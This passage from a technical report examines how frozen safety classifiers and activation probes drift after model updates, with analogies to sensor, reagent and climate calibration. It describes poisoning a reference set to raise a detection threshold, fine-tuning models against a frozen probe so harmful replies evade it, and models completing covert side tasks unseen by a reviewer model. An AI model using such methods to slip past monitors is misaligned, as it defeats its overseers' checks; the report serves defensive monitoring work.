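The arithmetic of sensor correction carries over too. In the earlier example of the estimated-rate check, an update moved the mean benign score from −4 to −3.6 and the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.7. If the update changed the scores linearly, its gain was 1.7/1.5 = 1.13 and its offset was −3.6 + 1.13 × 4 = 0.93. The operator can correct each new score s to (s − 0.93)/1.13, as a technician corrects a drifted sensor. Alternatively, the operator can move the threshold from −0.2 to 0.71, and the classifier will flag the same prompts.

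A technician who measures a sensor at 0 and 100 knows the true value at both ends of the scale, but the operator of a classifier estimates offset and gain from benign prompts, which mostly lie at the low end, and has to assume that harmful prompts moved along the same line. That assumption did not quite hold when Mistral's base model became a chat model, and detection stayed below its old level after the threshold was back on target. A labeled canary set provides the missing measurement at the high end.

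### Software changes in steps

A frozen classifier does not wear out as a physical sensor can. Given the same activations, it will return the same score in three years, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Its error on a fixed set of prompts therefore stays constant between model updates and can jump at each update. Laboratories calculate recalibration intervals for sensors from a drift rate, such as 0.02 units a month, but a frozen classifier has no such rate, so its age does not matter if the model has stayed the same.

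Past updates are also a poor guide to the next one. After ten updates without a failure, the risk of failure per update could still be as high as 26%, even if it were the same each time, because at that risk ten successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time. Real updates differ in what the developer changed, so the record is even less useful for predicting the next result. A laboratory can reasonably extend the interval for an instrument that keeps passing, but an operator whose classifier keeps passing still has to check it after the next update.

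Traffic changes gradually as users move on to other topics and languages, so even an unchanged reference set can go out of date. The time since the last check therefore matters mainly because of changes in the prompts, not in the classifier's weights.

### Harm has no reference standard

A thermometer can be traced through a chain of calibrations to a national standard for temperature, but there is no such standard for harm. People, or language models following a written policy, decide which prompts count as harmful, and when they disagree, no better instrument can settle the matter. An operator's error rates are therefore relative to one policy and one group of labelers. For example, two companies can both report a false-positive rate of 1% while flagging quite different prompts.

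Errors in the reference set can easily be as large as the effect the operator is looking for. If 0.5% of the prompts in a set labeled benign are harmful, and the classifier flags 75% of harmful prompts, a false-positive rate of 1% will appear to be about 1.4%.

Someone who can write to the reference set can do much more damage. Shire and Kim planted harmful prompts in a set of 1,000, choosing the ones the probe scored highest after the update, and then reset the threshold for a 1% target. Five or ten planted prompts, depending on the update, were enough to lower detection by 10 percentage points. With ten, the classifier flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. If the ten planted prompts have the ten highest scores in the set, the threshold ends up among the highest harmful scores, and almost all other prompts score below it and pass.

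A laboratory that doubts its reference weight can send it to another laboratory with a better one, but an operator has to rely on restricting who can edit the prompts, logging every edit and getting second opinions on the labels. Only a few labels need a second opinion, because few prompts decide the threshold. Reading the 30 highest-scoring prompts before each threshold reset would take a few minutes and should expose an attack like this one.

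### The model may be both instrument and object

A technician calibrates a thermometer by putting it in a bath whose temperature does not depend on the thermometer. Whether an activation probe has a similarly independent reference depends on what the probe detects.

Some probes detect harmful prompts. Updating the underlying model does not change the prompts, so the model is in effect part of the instrument. The update is like fitting a new sensing element behind an old dial, and the operator can test the updated model and existing probe together on stored prompts.

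Other probes detect something about the model itself, such as whether it is answering dishonestly. If dishonesty scores halve after an update, the new model may give fewer dishonest answers, or the probe may have become worse at detecting them. Re-scoring the stored prompts cannot show which, because the new model answers them differently. Somebody has to judge the new answers without the probe and compare those judgments with the scores. A text classifier that reads outputs has a milder form of the same problem.

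### Every copy changes at once

Operators of air monitors and ocean floats can compare a suspect sensor with others nearby. If 25 sensors have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the error of their average has a standard deviation of only 0.2. A company may run a model on thousands of machines, but they all hold the same weights. Once an update has reached them, 25 copies give matching results, and averaging those results doesn't reduce the error. Physical sensors can also share a fault, as Argo's salinity sensors did, but copies of a model normally share theirs.

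A comparison is informative only if it includes something the update did not change. The old model is the obvious choice. A classifier built on another model can also help, as when Leong used Llama Guard 3 to identify prompts that had fooled a different classifier.

### People adapt, and training can defeat a probe

Unlike a gas sensor, a safety classifier faces people who are trying to fool it. They reword harmful requests until one gets through, then share what worked. The classifier's detection rate on real attacks can therefore fall while its rate on the stored canary prompts stays the same, so the operator has to keep adding recent attacks to the canary set.

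Developers can also train a model against a probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a September 2026 study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, used this as a way to make models safer. The team started with two models that readily comply with harmful requests. One was an early Mistral 7B chat model, and the other was Llama 3 8B with its tendency to refuse removed. They fitted linear probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies, then fine-tuned each model for 50 steps to lower the probe's score on the model's own replies. For a token with score z, the penalty was

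max(0, 1 + z)

which is zero once the score is −1 or lower. A second penalty discouraged changes in how the model answered ordinary requests.

When the probe stayed frozen, the first penalty fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful help. An independent judge still gave their replies an average score above 0.40 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless replies remained separable, but both groups had shifted along the probe's direction until the harmful ones fell below its fixed boundary, so the probe no longer flagged them.

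When the team refitted the probe after every step, the models became much less harmful, although they often reinterpreted requests or produced garbled text instead of refusing. By the end, the refitted probes had rotated by up to about 90 degrees from the original. In the earlier geometric example, a turn of that size would remove all of a frozen probe's signal. Tsatsos found turns of 17 to 35 degrees after ordinary training, but those were angles between class averages rather than probe weights. With thousands of coordinates, two very different sets of probe weights can separate the same data, so the model's representation of harm may have turned less than the probes did.

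New probes trained from scratch on the fine-tuned models still worked, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents this as evidence that developers can train on a probe without losing the ability to monitor the model. That conclusion is about new probes, though, and an operator who kept the old one would have lost almost all ability to monitor the model.

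A reference set would probably have revealed this failure, because the harmless scores fell along with the harmful ones. It would not reveal every such failure. In Shire and Kim's attack, a fine-tuned model hid one category of harm while the harmless scores stayed close to normal. The study also doesn't show what stronger training would do. An operator should therefore ask whether the developer used the probe, or a similar one, in training. If so, it makes sense to refit the probe whatever the reference set shows, and to test it against a measure of harm that was not used in training.

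### Where software has the advantage

A laboratory usually discovers that an instrument has drifted after people have relied on it, perhaps for a year. But an operator who gets a new model before its release can measure the classifier's operating point and correct it before any user is affected.

The operator can also rerun the classifier on exactly the same inputs, but can't re-expose an air sensor to last month's air. Suppose the classifier flags 10 of 1,000 stored benign prompts with the old model and 30 with the new one. If 8 prompts were flagged both times, then 2 were flagged only before the update and 22 only after it. If the update had no overall effect, those 24 changed verdicts would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 2 would happen by chance about once in 28,000 tries. The operator can also read the 22 prompts to see what they have in common.

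The old and new models can run at the same time. If the provider assigns users to them at random, a wave of attacks should affect both groups alike, so a difference in flag rates suggests that the model change is the cause. With 10,000 benign prompts in each group and a flag rate of 1%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14 percentage points. The provider can also return everyone to the old model if something goes wrong, whereas wear in a physical sensor can't be undone.

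Only an operator who controls the release has these advantages. Shire and Kim assume the operator does not know when an update will arrive, which may be true of a company that builds on another company's model. Exact replay is also harder for classifiers that process a model's outputs, because most models generate text partly at random. The operator may need several replies to each prompt to separate the effect of the update from chance.

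### New reagent lots in clinical laboratories

When a clinical laboratory switches to a new lot of reagent, the change resembles a model update more closely than slow drift does. The laboratory's analyzer measures a substance in blood by mixing the sample with the reagent, which a supplier manufactures in lots. Each new lot suddenly replaces part of what turns a sample into a reading, even though the analyzer stays the same.

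Johansen, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change*, set out a check in two stages. This is a guideline of the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), and its demanding part comes only once for each test:

1. Before any new lot arrives, the laboratory decides how large a difference would matter to patients, called the critical difference. It also chooses the concentrations to test, the number of samples and a rejection limit.
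2. For each new lot, it measures the same patient samples with both lots and averages the differences. If the average exceeds the limit, staff investigate before using the lot.

In one example from the guideline, the critical difference is three times the test's normal scatter, and the laboratory wants at least a 90% chance of detecting a shift that large. Three patient samples are enough if the rejection limit is 0.6 times the critical difference. Suppose the scatter is 1 unit, so the critical difference is 3 and the limit is 1.8. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of √2, and the average of three such differences has a standard deviation of √(2/3), or about 0.82. If the new lot reads 3 units too high, the average has a 92.9% chance of exceeding 1.8. If the lots are identical, the average will exceed the limit in one direction or the other about 2.7% of the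 time.

The samples come from patients because manufactured control materials, which laboratories measure regularly as check standards, can react with a new reagent differently from real blood. *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from a Nanjing hospital. In November 2017, staff there accidentally began using a new reagent lot for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, without checking it first.

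| Sample | Old lot (μmol/L) | New lot (μmol/L) |
|---|---|---|
| Control material 1 | 135.0 | 134.6 |
| Control material 2 | 449.5 | 445.0 |
| One patient | 132.1 | 237.3 |
| Another patient | 134.3 | 142.0 |

The control materials showed no problem, yet 20 patient samples read 34% higher on average with the new lot. With the old lot, the two patients in the table had almost the same reading as the first control material, but with the new lot one result rose by 80% and the other by 6%. No single correction for offset and gain could have fixed both. Staff became suspicious because several results did not fit the patients' symptoms. The median for the 360 patients tested that day was 102 μmol/L, while the daily medians of the previous month had all been between 61 and 70. The laboratory retested all 360 with the old lot before it issued any reports.

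A classifier's reference set has to respond to an update as real traffic does. Like a control material, a tidy collection of instructions may be stable but uninformative. CLSI's *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change Implementation Guide* puts patient samples first in its flow chart. If patient results agree between lots but the control material's results have shifted, the laboratory accepts the new lot and changes the control's target value.

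The samples should also lie near the values at which doctors make decisions. *Research and discussion on the evaluation scheme of reagent lot‐to‐lot differences* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 62 of 245 measurements from a year of lot checks for 16 tests were near such a value. A classifier's reference set has the same weakness if it is full of prompts that no classifier would flag.

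The analogy with reagents has limits. Three samples can reveal a shift in creatinine because each one measures it directly, but checking a 1% false-positive rate takes hundreds or thousands of prompts. A laboratory can refuse a bad lot, whereas a company that rents a model may have no way to keep the old one. Training might also teach a model to evade the test, which can't happen with a reagent.

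Comparing each reagent lot only with the one before it can miss gradual drift. *Calibration*, an article on medical laboratories, cites a Norwegian study in which glucose readings rose over more than seven years, both in people with diabetes and in people presumed healthy. The cause was a succession of reagent lots. Similarly, if ten updates each raise a classifier's false-positive rate by 10%, every update would pass a check for doubling since the previous release, but together they would multiply the rate by about 2.6. The operator should compare each new rate with the original target as well as with the previous release.

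### Overlapping instruments in climate records

Climatologists face the opposite risk, that a new instrument will introduce a change into the record when the climate has not changed. The temperature record from a weather station in Vernon, British Columbia, has artificial steps in 1957 and 1981, when staff moved the thermometer screen, and in 1991, when they repainted it and replaced the thermometers. *Guidelines for Managing Changes in Climate Observation Programmes* (Street, Allsopp and Durocher, 2007), written for the World Meteorological Organization, uses this example to argue for running old and new instruments side by side.

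The station keeps both instruments at the same site for at least one year and preferably two, and archives both sets of readings. Analysts then calculate an adjustment for each month. They can end the overlap when the uncertainty of every monthly adjustment is within ±0.2 °C at 95% confidence. If the daily differences between two thermometers are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, reaching that precision takes (1.96 × 0.5/0.2)² = 24 days of readings for each month, so one year is enough. At 0.7 °C it takes 47 days, which is longer than any month, so the overlap has to continue into a second year.

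Australia's weather bureau spent about A$506,000 on a two-year overlap, with parallel readings at 31 sites, not counting administration and analysis. With those included, the cost was about 0.3% of the bureau's spending on data collection and management over the same period. If an overlap is impossible, Street and colleagues suggest estimating the step in the readings from at least three to five nearby stations that did not change. A software operator usually doesn't have this option.

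For example, from December 2020 to April 2022, the sea-level satellite Sentinel-6 Michael Freilich and its predecessor, Jason-3, flew less than a minute apart along the same track, so they measured practically the same water. *Global cross calibration of the Jason 3 and Sentinel 6 Michael Freilich* reports that their sea-level readings differed by 1.1 to 1.2 cm on average. Without a correction, switching satellites would have added a false jump to the sea-level record equal to about three years of rise at recent rates.

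*Benefits of a second tandem flight phase* (Ablain, Lalau and colleagues, 2025) reports that such overlaps determine the global offset between two satellites to about ±0.5 mm. Because the overlaps last only 9 to 12 months, they cannot reveal a drift slower than 1.0 to 1.5 mm a year. The paper proposes bringing the older satellite back for a second overlap some years later. If each month's comparison has an independent error of 0.5 mm, a four-month average has an error of 0.25 mm. Two such averages taken four years apart give the drift to within √2 × 0.25/4, or about 0.09 mm a year, close to the paper's estimate of less than 0.1 mm a year.

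An operator can do much the same by running the old and new models on the same prompts. With stored prompts this takes hours instead of years, because there are no seasons to wait for. Repeating the run later on the same prompts would add nothing, because neither model has changed. A new run on recent traffic would show whether a correction fitted on last year's prompts still holds, but this is only possible if the operator has kept the old model.

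Climatologists have also had to correct more than averages. The Royal Statistical Society's *Adjustment of climate data over time* describes percentile matching, which uses overlapping records to align the whole distribution of daily temperatures at two locations, month by month. Berlin's score mapping applies a similar idea to detectors. The extremes are the hardest to get right, which matters for classifiers because their thresholds usually lie among extreme scores. Street and colleagues report that estimates based on neighboring stations are good for monthly and annual temperatures but have larger errors for daily values, especially extreme ones.

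Climatologists can take years over an adjustment and revise it later, as long as they keep the raw readings. A classifier acts on each score immediately, so a later correction can't take back an answer a user has already received.

Users also respond to the model they are talking to, whereas the weather doesn't change with the thermometer. An operator can test the classifier without affecting users by sending copies of live prompts to the new model and hiding its replies. But every prompt after the first in a conversation is partly a reaction to the old model's replies, so the operator can learn how people behave with the new model only once some of them are using it.

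## Which events should trigger a recalibration check?

The main reason to check a frozen classifier is a change in something around it. Researchers who have studied model updates disagree about how to respond, with advice ranging from retraining the classifier every time to reusing it unchanged.

### Retrain, revalidate, reuse or re-measure

Sahoo and colleagues give the strictest advice, which is to treat a classifier as specific to one version of the model and retrain it at every update. They argue that failures can go unnoticed, as in their simulation, where the classifier's confidence stayed high. They also recommend running labeled test prompts at every update, which they say is uncommon.

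The case for testing is stronger than the case for automatic retraining. The collapse came from simulated noise, and real updates have done much less damage to the ranking. Retraining also still requires measurement, because a retrained probe needs a new threshold.

Duan recommends revalidating probes after any change to the weights, including small adapters, and retraining only those that realignment fails to repair. Duan suggests quick spot checks after quantisation rather than exempting it, because methods that compress only the weights still caused large drops in AUROC in 3.3% of cells.

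Tsatsos concludes that outside auditors can reuse a probe on successors of the model it was trained on, because the ranking held up in four model families. Otherwise, auditors would have to collect labeled prompts, extract activations and fit a new probe for every release. The conclusion applies to the probe's weights but not to its threshold, which Tsatsos says needs recalibration on each new dataset. On the four base models, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, even though only the prompts had changed.

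Shire and Kim recommend re-measuring the false-positive rate after every update, at the target rate in use, because a result at one target may not hold at another. They cite similar advice from two groups. Das and Fioretto recommend retraining probes after fine-tuning and recalibrating them after model updates, and an anonymous study recommends revalidating a probe at its operating point after every update.

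Much of the conflict arises because the papers measure different things. An operator can follow both Tsatsos's advice and Shire and Kim's by keeping the probe's weights and resetting its threshold. Duan's lighter treatment of quantisation, like Tsatsos's advice, is based only on the ranking.

How often fine-tuning damages the ranking itself is still disputed, and retraining by default makes sense only if such damage is common. An operator doesn't have to settle this, because re-scoring the probe's old labeled prompts on the new model shows whether the ranking has held on those prompts. Unless the developer has trained the model against the probe, the sensible default is to measure first and retrain if the ranking has deteriorated.

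### Predicting which probes will fail

An operator with many probes may not have time to revalidate them all at once. Duan therefore built a predictor that estimates how much AUROC a probe will lose, using only information available before anyone tests it on the updated model. The inputs fall into four groups:

- a description of the case, such as the model, the type of probe, the update and the layer;
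- the probe's performance on the old model, including its AUROC and calibration error;
- signs of fragility, such as how little the probe exceeded the minimum acceptable AUROC, and combinations of the fine-tune's purpose with the probe's subject;
- the geometry of the old activations, such as the distance between the harmful and harmless averages relative to the spread within each class.

The predictor is worth using only if it beats simple averages. For example, an operator could forecast the loss for a probe at layer 12 after LoRA by averaging past losses at that layer after LoRA. Duan tried eight averages of this kind and four standard machine-learning methods. Each test left one category, such as one type of update, out of the training data and measured how well each method ranked the left-out cells by loss. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no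 relation.

| Left out of training | Best simple average | Best predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update (12 tests) | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One type of probe (4 tests) | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One model (2 tests) | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |
| One family of updates (6 tests) | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |

Duan decided beforehand that a gain of at least 0.05 in two of the four rows would count as success, and three rows gained that much. The smallest gain was in predicting results on an unseen model, which is what an operator with a different model would need to do. There were only two models, so each test used results from one to predict those on the other.

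The largest gain is less impressive than it looks because Duan counts LoRA and merged LoRA as separate families, although they damaged almost exactly the same cells. When the test left out one, its near copy remained in the training data. The result therefore provides little evidence about a wholly new kind of update, such as turning a base model into a chat model.

Most of the predictor's accuracy came from the simplest inputs. In a separate comparison, the case description alone gave a correlation of 0.669, and adding all the other inputs raised it to 0.703. An operator could probably get much of the benefit by keeping a written record of which kinds of update have damaged which probes.

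The predictor can still save work. When there was time to revalidate 30% of the cells, choosing them by its ranking caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. But an operator might skip a necessary check because the predicted risk is low. Duan found large drops in 43% of probes after LoRA. At that rate, an operator who checks the 30 riskiest of 100 probes will miss at least 13 large drops, even with a perfect ranking.

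A more serious problem is that the predictor forecasts changes in AUROC. Even a perfect forecast of large AUROC drops would have flagged none of the 18 results that Shire and Kim report, although the frozen threshold failed in 11 of them. Duan describes the predictor's role as "triage, not certification" and warns that it must not replace re-measurement.

Skipping a check on a probe that reads prompts also saves little. Running 1,000 stored prompts through the new model once produces activations at every layer, so the operator can re-score all the probes that share those prompts. Classifiers that read replies need new human labels after each update. Those labels are scarce, so predicting which classifiers an update will affect is more useful for deciding where to use them. In a comparison of 12 cells, Duan found that AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the reply and by 0.030 for those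 that read the prompt, which is a reason to check the reply probes first.

### What developers disclose

Research on frozen probes does not show that companies leave their probes frozen. Shire and Kim say their study assumes that companies do, and they make no claim about deployed systems. Public documents from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describe some of what it does when a model changes.

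Anthropic's classifiers learn from synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents this partly as a way to update the safeguards when threats change. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version with two stages. A linear probe screens every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. For that traffic, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's log-odds plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

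A model update can therefore disturb this system in two ways. If it adds 1 to every log-odds from the probe, more conversations reach the second stage, and their final scores each rise by 0.55 even if the second classifier's score stays the same.

The probe read activations from Claude Sonnet 4 in the earlier experiments and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the production system. This suggests that the team fitted a new probe, but the main text gives no procedure for moving a probe or its threshold to a new model. Cunningham and colleagues tested the complete system for a month in a shadow deployment, where it scored real Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on it, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates are close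 if nearly all traffic is harmless, but neither measures how many harmful queries the system missed that month.

Anthropic has since changed its classifiers both with and without a new model. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Claude Fable 5 launched with new classifier models trained on harmful cybersecurity exchanges and automated attacks. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the biology classifier but not Fable 5 itself. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff rewrote the rules with expert advice, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked it again. In testing, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no detection rate.

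The next release, in September, changed the model, the cybersecurity safeguards and the policy at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes updated cybersecurity safeguards and the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. The new policy allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic tested the safeguards against the new model and reported that the classifiers fired consistently across its cybersecurity evaluations and that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. In describing how the cybersecurity safeguards work, Anthropic does not state whether it refitted the probe to the new weights or how it set the threshold.

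Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks, accepting that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. Such an increase in capability is a reason to recalibrate even when the classifiers' scores haven't changed. If a missed attack can do more damage with the new model, the old target rate may no longer be right.

The same document shows that test results are hard to interpret when the model and its monitor change together. Anthropic uses a language model to review other models' work after the fact, and it replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 in that role. In one test of covert side tasks, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, completed 15% of the tasks undetected by the old reviewer. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, completed 22% undetected by the new reviewer when it answered without extended reasoning, and 13.9%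 with it. These figures can't show how much the new reviewer helped. Testing Mythos Preview against the new reviewer would separate the effects of the two changes.

### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal procedure for medical device software that changes after approval. Since December 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without filing a new application for each one.

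The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalized in December 2024, calls for a plan with three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for carrying them out, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and the release of the update. A similar plan for a safety classifier might allow the operator to refit a probe for each new model, as long as the probe's error rates on fixed test prompts stay within stated limits. Setting those limits in advance would stop the operator from relaxing them after a disappointing result.

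The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, to monitor performance throughout the system's life and have it assessed again after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial, which resembles the FDA's approach.

The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers who sign it agree to update their safety report when they have reason to believe that its justification no longer holds, for example after further training, new tools or a serious incident. If they plan the change themselves, they have to finish updating the report before they release the change. They also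 agree to update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

If a report relied on a classifier that failed after an update, the developer could therefore need to write a new one. But the code does not prescribe a false-positive rate or a particular test for safety classifiers, so developers choose their own. Anthropic describes its procedures in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says covers both the EU code and California's law on frontier AI.

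### A minimum check for each event

Shire and Kim ran one model with the same weights on two types of graphics processor. The activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer. This result comes from a single model, but it suggests that new hardware alone seldom requires more than a spot check.

A company that regularly repeats the same fine-tuning recipe should check each result, because one run passing does not guarantee that the next will. When Duan trained three adapters for the same safety purpose with different random seeds, the median changes in AUROC differed by up to 0.024, about half of what Duan counts as a large drop.

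Shire and Kim counted how often frozen probes flagged XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are safe. After three updates that changed both the weights and the prompt format (the text around the user's prompt), the probes flagged these prompts 2.4, 5.2 and 10.4 times as often as before. After six updates that kept the format, they flagged them 0.27 to 2.2 times as often. The change of format may explain the difference, but the updates also differed in other ways.

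In one of those three updates, from Qwen2's chat model to Qwen2.5's, the probe's false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts rose by only 3%, but it flagged the XSTest prompts 2.4 times as often. The usual check re-scores only ordinary prompts, so it would have missed the extra false alarms on innocent questions about sensitive subjects. Operators should therefore include such questions in the reference set and report the flag rate for them separately.

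The operator can separate the effects of a new format and new weights by running the same prompts through all four combinations of old and new. Suppose the false-positive rate is 1.0% with the old weights and format, 2.1% with only the new format, 1.1% with only the new weights, and 2.4% with both. Most of the rise then comes from the format, which may be easier to change back than the model.

A new classifier needs testing on the operator's own traffic, because two classifiers that refuse at the same rate on public data may refuse at different rates in use. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems, which had different designs, to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the older system refused 0.073% and the newer one 0.038%.

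The table combines these results with those of earlier sections.

| Event | Minimum check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Recount flags on stored benign prompts at the threshold in use, and run the canary set by category. For a classifier that reads replies, generate and label new replies first | Measurement on open models of up to 9 billion parameters; judgment for larger ones |
| Fine-tune, however short | The same, plus AUROC on the old labeled prompts | Measurement, though studies disagree about how often the ranking suffers |
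| Quantisation | Recount flags on benign prompts, and run the canary set if the rate has moved or the harm is severe | Measurement for the ranking; judgment for the threshold |
| New prompt format or system text | Recount flags with the exact format that users' prompts will have, including on harmless prompts that sound harmful | Mostly judgment, because the measured cases also changed the weights |
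| Longer context | Run long harmless prompts, and long prompts with a harmful passage at different positions | Measurement on probes for Gemini |
| New model inside the classifier | Confirm that it returns valid scores for both harmful and harmless prompts, set a new threshold, then run the canary set | Measurement on several judges and classifiers |
| Policy change | Relabel the benign and canary sets, then measure both error rates | Mostly judgment, with one measured test of an added clause |
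| Unannounced change by a provider | Re-score stored prompts on a schedule, and treat a lasting shift as an update | Measurement for replaced judges; judgment for other changes |
| New hardware, same weights | Spot-check the flag rate on benign prompts | Measurement on one model |

These are minimum checks, and a release that combines several events needs the checks for each one. Fable 5.1, for example, combined new weights with updated classifiers and a changed policy.

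A customer using another company's model may learn of such changes late or never. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test of how often Fable 5 blocks harmless academic questions, warns that the provider may retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model. A customer who watches only for new version numbers would miss this. Even without access to the classifier's scores, the customer can send the same harmless prompts at intervals and count how many the service blocks or diverts to another model.

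## How often should checks run between model updates?

Between updates, a frozen classifier gives stored prompts the same scores, so re-scoring them can't reveal a change in what users send. The operator has to check recent traffic to detect such a change.

### What drifts while the model stays the same

A classifier's error rates can change between model updates as users bring new topics and languages. Suppose it flags 1% of benign prompts in English and 4% of those in another language. If the second language grows from 5% to 25% of benign traffic, the overall false-positive rate rises from 1.15% to 1.75%, although no prompt's score has changed. A larger share of harmful prompts, by itself, changes neither the false-positive rate nor the true-positive rate. Evasion is harder to notice because it lowers the true-positive rate without changing the scores of benign prompts.

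*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) is a benchmark for studying how attacks change over months. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and 19,650 benign queries, all from February to December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks come from dated copies of a website that listed current attacks. Because human labels are expensive, the paper proposes continuously retraining the detector on its own labels. However, the detector may label an attack as harmless and then learn from that mistake.

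Leong notes that human labels also rarely arrive in real time, so a periodic evaluation may find a failure only after days or weeks. How long the failure lasts depends partly on how often somebody checks.

### A cost-based interval

Suppose each check costs C, the classifier loses its calibration r times a day on average, and each day of undetected failure costs L. If the operator checks every t days, the checks cost C/t a day. A failure is about equally likely at any point between two checks, so it lasts t/2 days on average before the next check finds it. Failures therefore cost about rLt/2 a day, and the total is

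cost per day = C/t + rLt/2

The derivative, −C/t² + rL/2, is zero at the cheapest interval:

t = √(2C/(rL))

In an invented example, a check costs $400, the classifier loses calibration once every 90 days on average, and an undetected failure costs $2,000 a day. The best interval between checks is √(2 × 400 × 90/2,000) = √36 = 6 days.

| Interval | Checks, per day | Undetected failures, per day | Total per day |
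|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $400 | $11 | $411 |
| 3 days | $133 | $33 | $167 |
| 6 days | $67 | $67 | $133 |
| 12 days | $33 | $133 | $167 |
| 30 days | $13 | $333 | $347 |

The operator rarely knows r, but the best interval depends only on its square root, so errors in estimating r have a smaller effect. If failures are four times as frequent as estimated, the best interval is 3 days, and if they are a quarter as frequent, it is 12 days. In both cases, continuing to check every 6 days costs only 25% more than the minimum.

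L is the less certain input, because estimates of the cost of a day of missed attacks could differ by a factor of 100. If the true cost is $200,000 a day, the best interval is about 14 hours, and checking every 6 days costs five times the minimum. An operator should therefore set separate intervals for harms with very different costs, such as spam and help with weapons.

The formula also assumes that every check finds every failure. If each check independently has an 80% chance of finding a failure, the average failure lasts 0.75t instead of 0.5t, and the best interval in the example falls to 4.9 days. If reviewers take three days to return their labels, each failure lasts three days longer, which adds $67 a day whatever the interval.

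The formula does not suit failures that happen on known dates. Suppose every failure in the example comes from a model update, and updates arrive every 90 days. One check on each release day costs $4.44 a day and leaves no failure undetected. Checking every 6 days regardless of release dates would cost $133 a day. The rate r should therefore count only failures that begin between updates. If three-quarters of the failures come from updates, r falls to one in 360 days, and the interval between routine checks rises to 12 days.

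### Drift in hospital risk models

Medicine has some of the longest records of how models perform without updates. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained seven models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to predict which patients would develop kidney injury, then tested them on the next nine years of admissions. All seven ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* adds that AUROC, which measures this ranking, stayed around 0.75 while the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

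The same article describes a larger drift in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In data on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, the model predicted average mortality of 5.6% in 2001, when actual mortality was 4.1%. By 2011, predicted mortality had risen to 7.6% and actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%, so the model predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred.

These studies measure probability calibration, which, unlike a false-positive rate, can change just because the outcome becomes rarer. They all show that a frozen model can lose calibration over several years while still ranking cases well. *Validation is not enough* reports that calibration also worsened before AUROC in deployed clinical systems. Missing inputs and late data tracked the decline better than changes in the patient population did. It may therefore be worth monitoring a safety classifier for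 missing scores and truncated prompts as well as new topics.

Davis, Lasko and colleagues advise hospitals to respond to periods of rapid drift instead of relying only on updates once or twice a year. In later work, Davis, Greevy and colleagues used a statistical test to decide when and how extensively to update a model. The updates it led to were usually occasional, simple recalibrations, and the resulting predictions were better calibrated than those of models refitted every year or never updated.

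How often to update depends on what the update changes. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) tested update schedules on six years of US lung transplant data, with about 456 patients and 60 deaths per quarter. The researchers updated a model of one-year survival every one, two, four or eight quarters, using only the data since the last update. One method corrected only the intercept, which shifts every patient's predicted log-odds by the same amount. Another refitted all 15 parameters. The table gives the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic, which measures the gap between predicted and observed deaths and is lower when calibration is better.

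| Time between updates | Gap, intercept only | Gap, full refit | AUROC, full refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 29 | 358 | 0.570 |
| 2 quarters | 29 | 107 | 0.582 |
| 4 quarters | 39 | 56 | 0.592 |
| 8 quarters | 70 | 77 | 0.601 |
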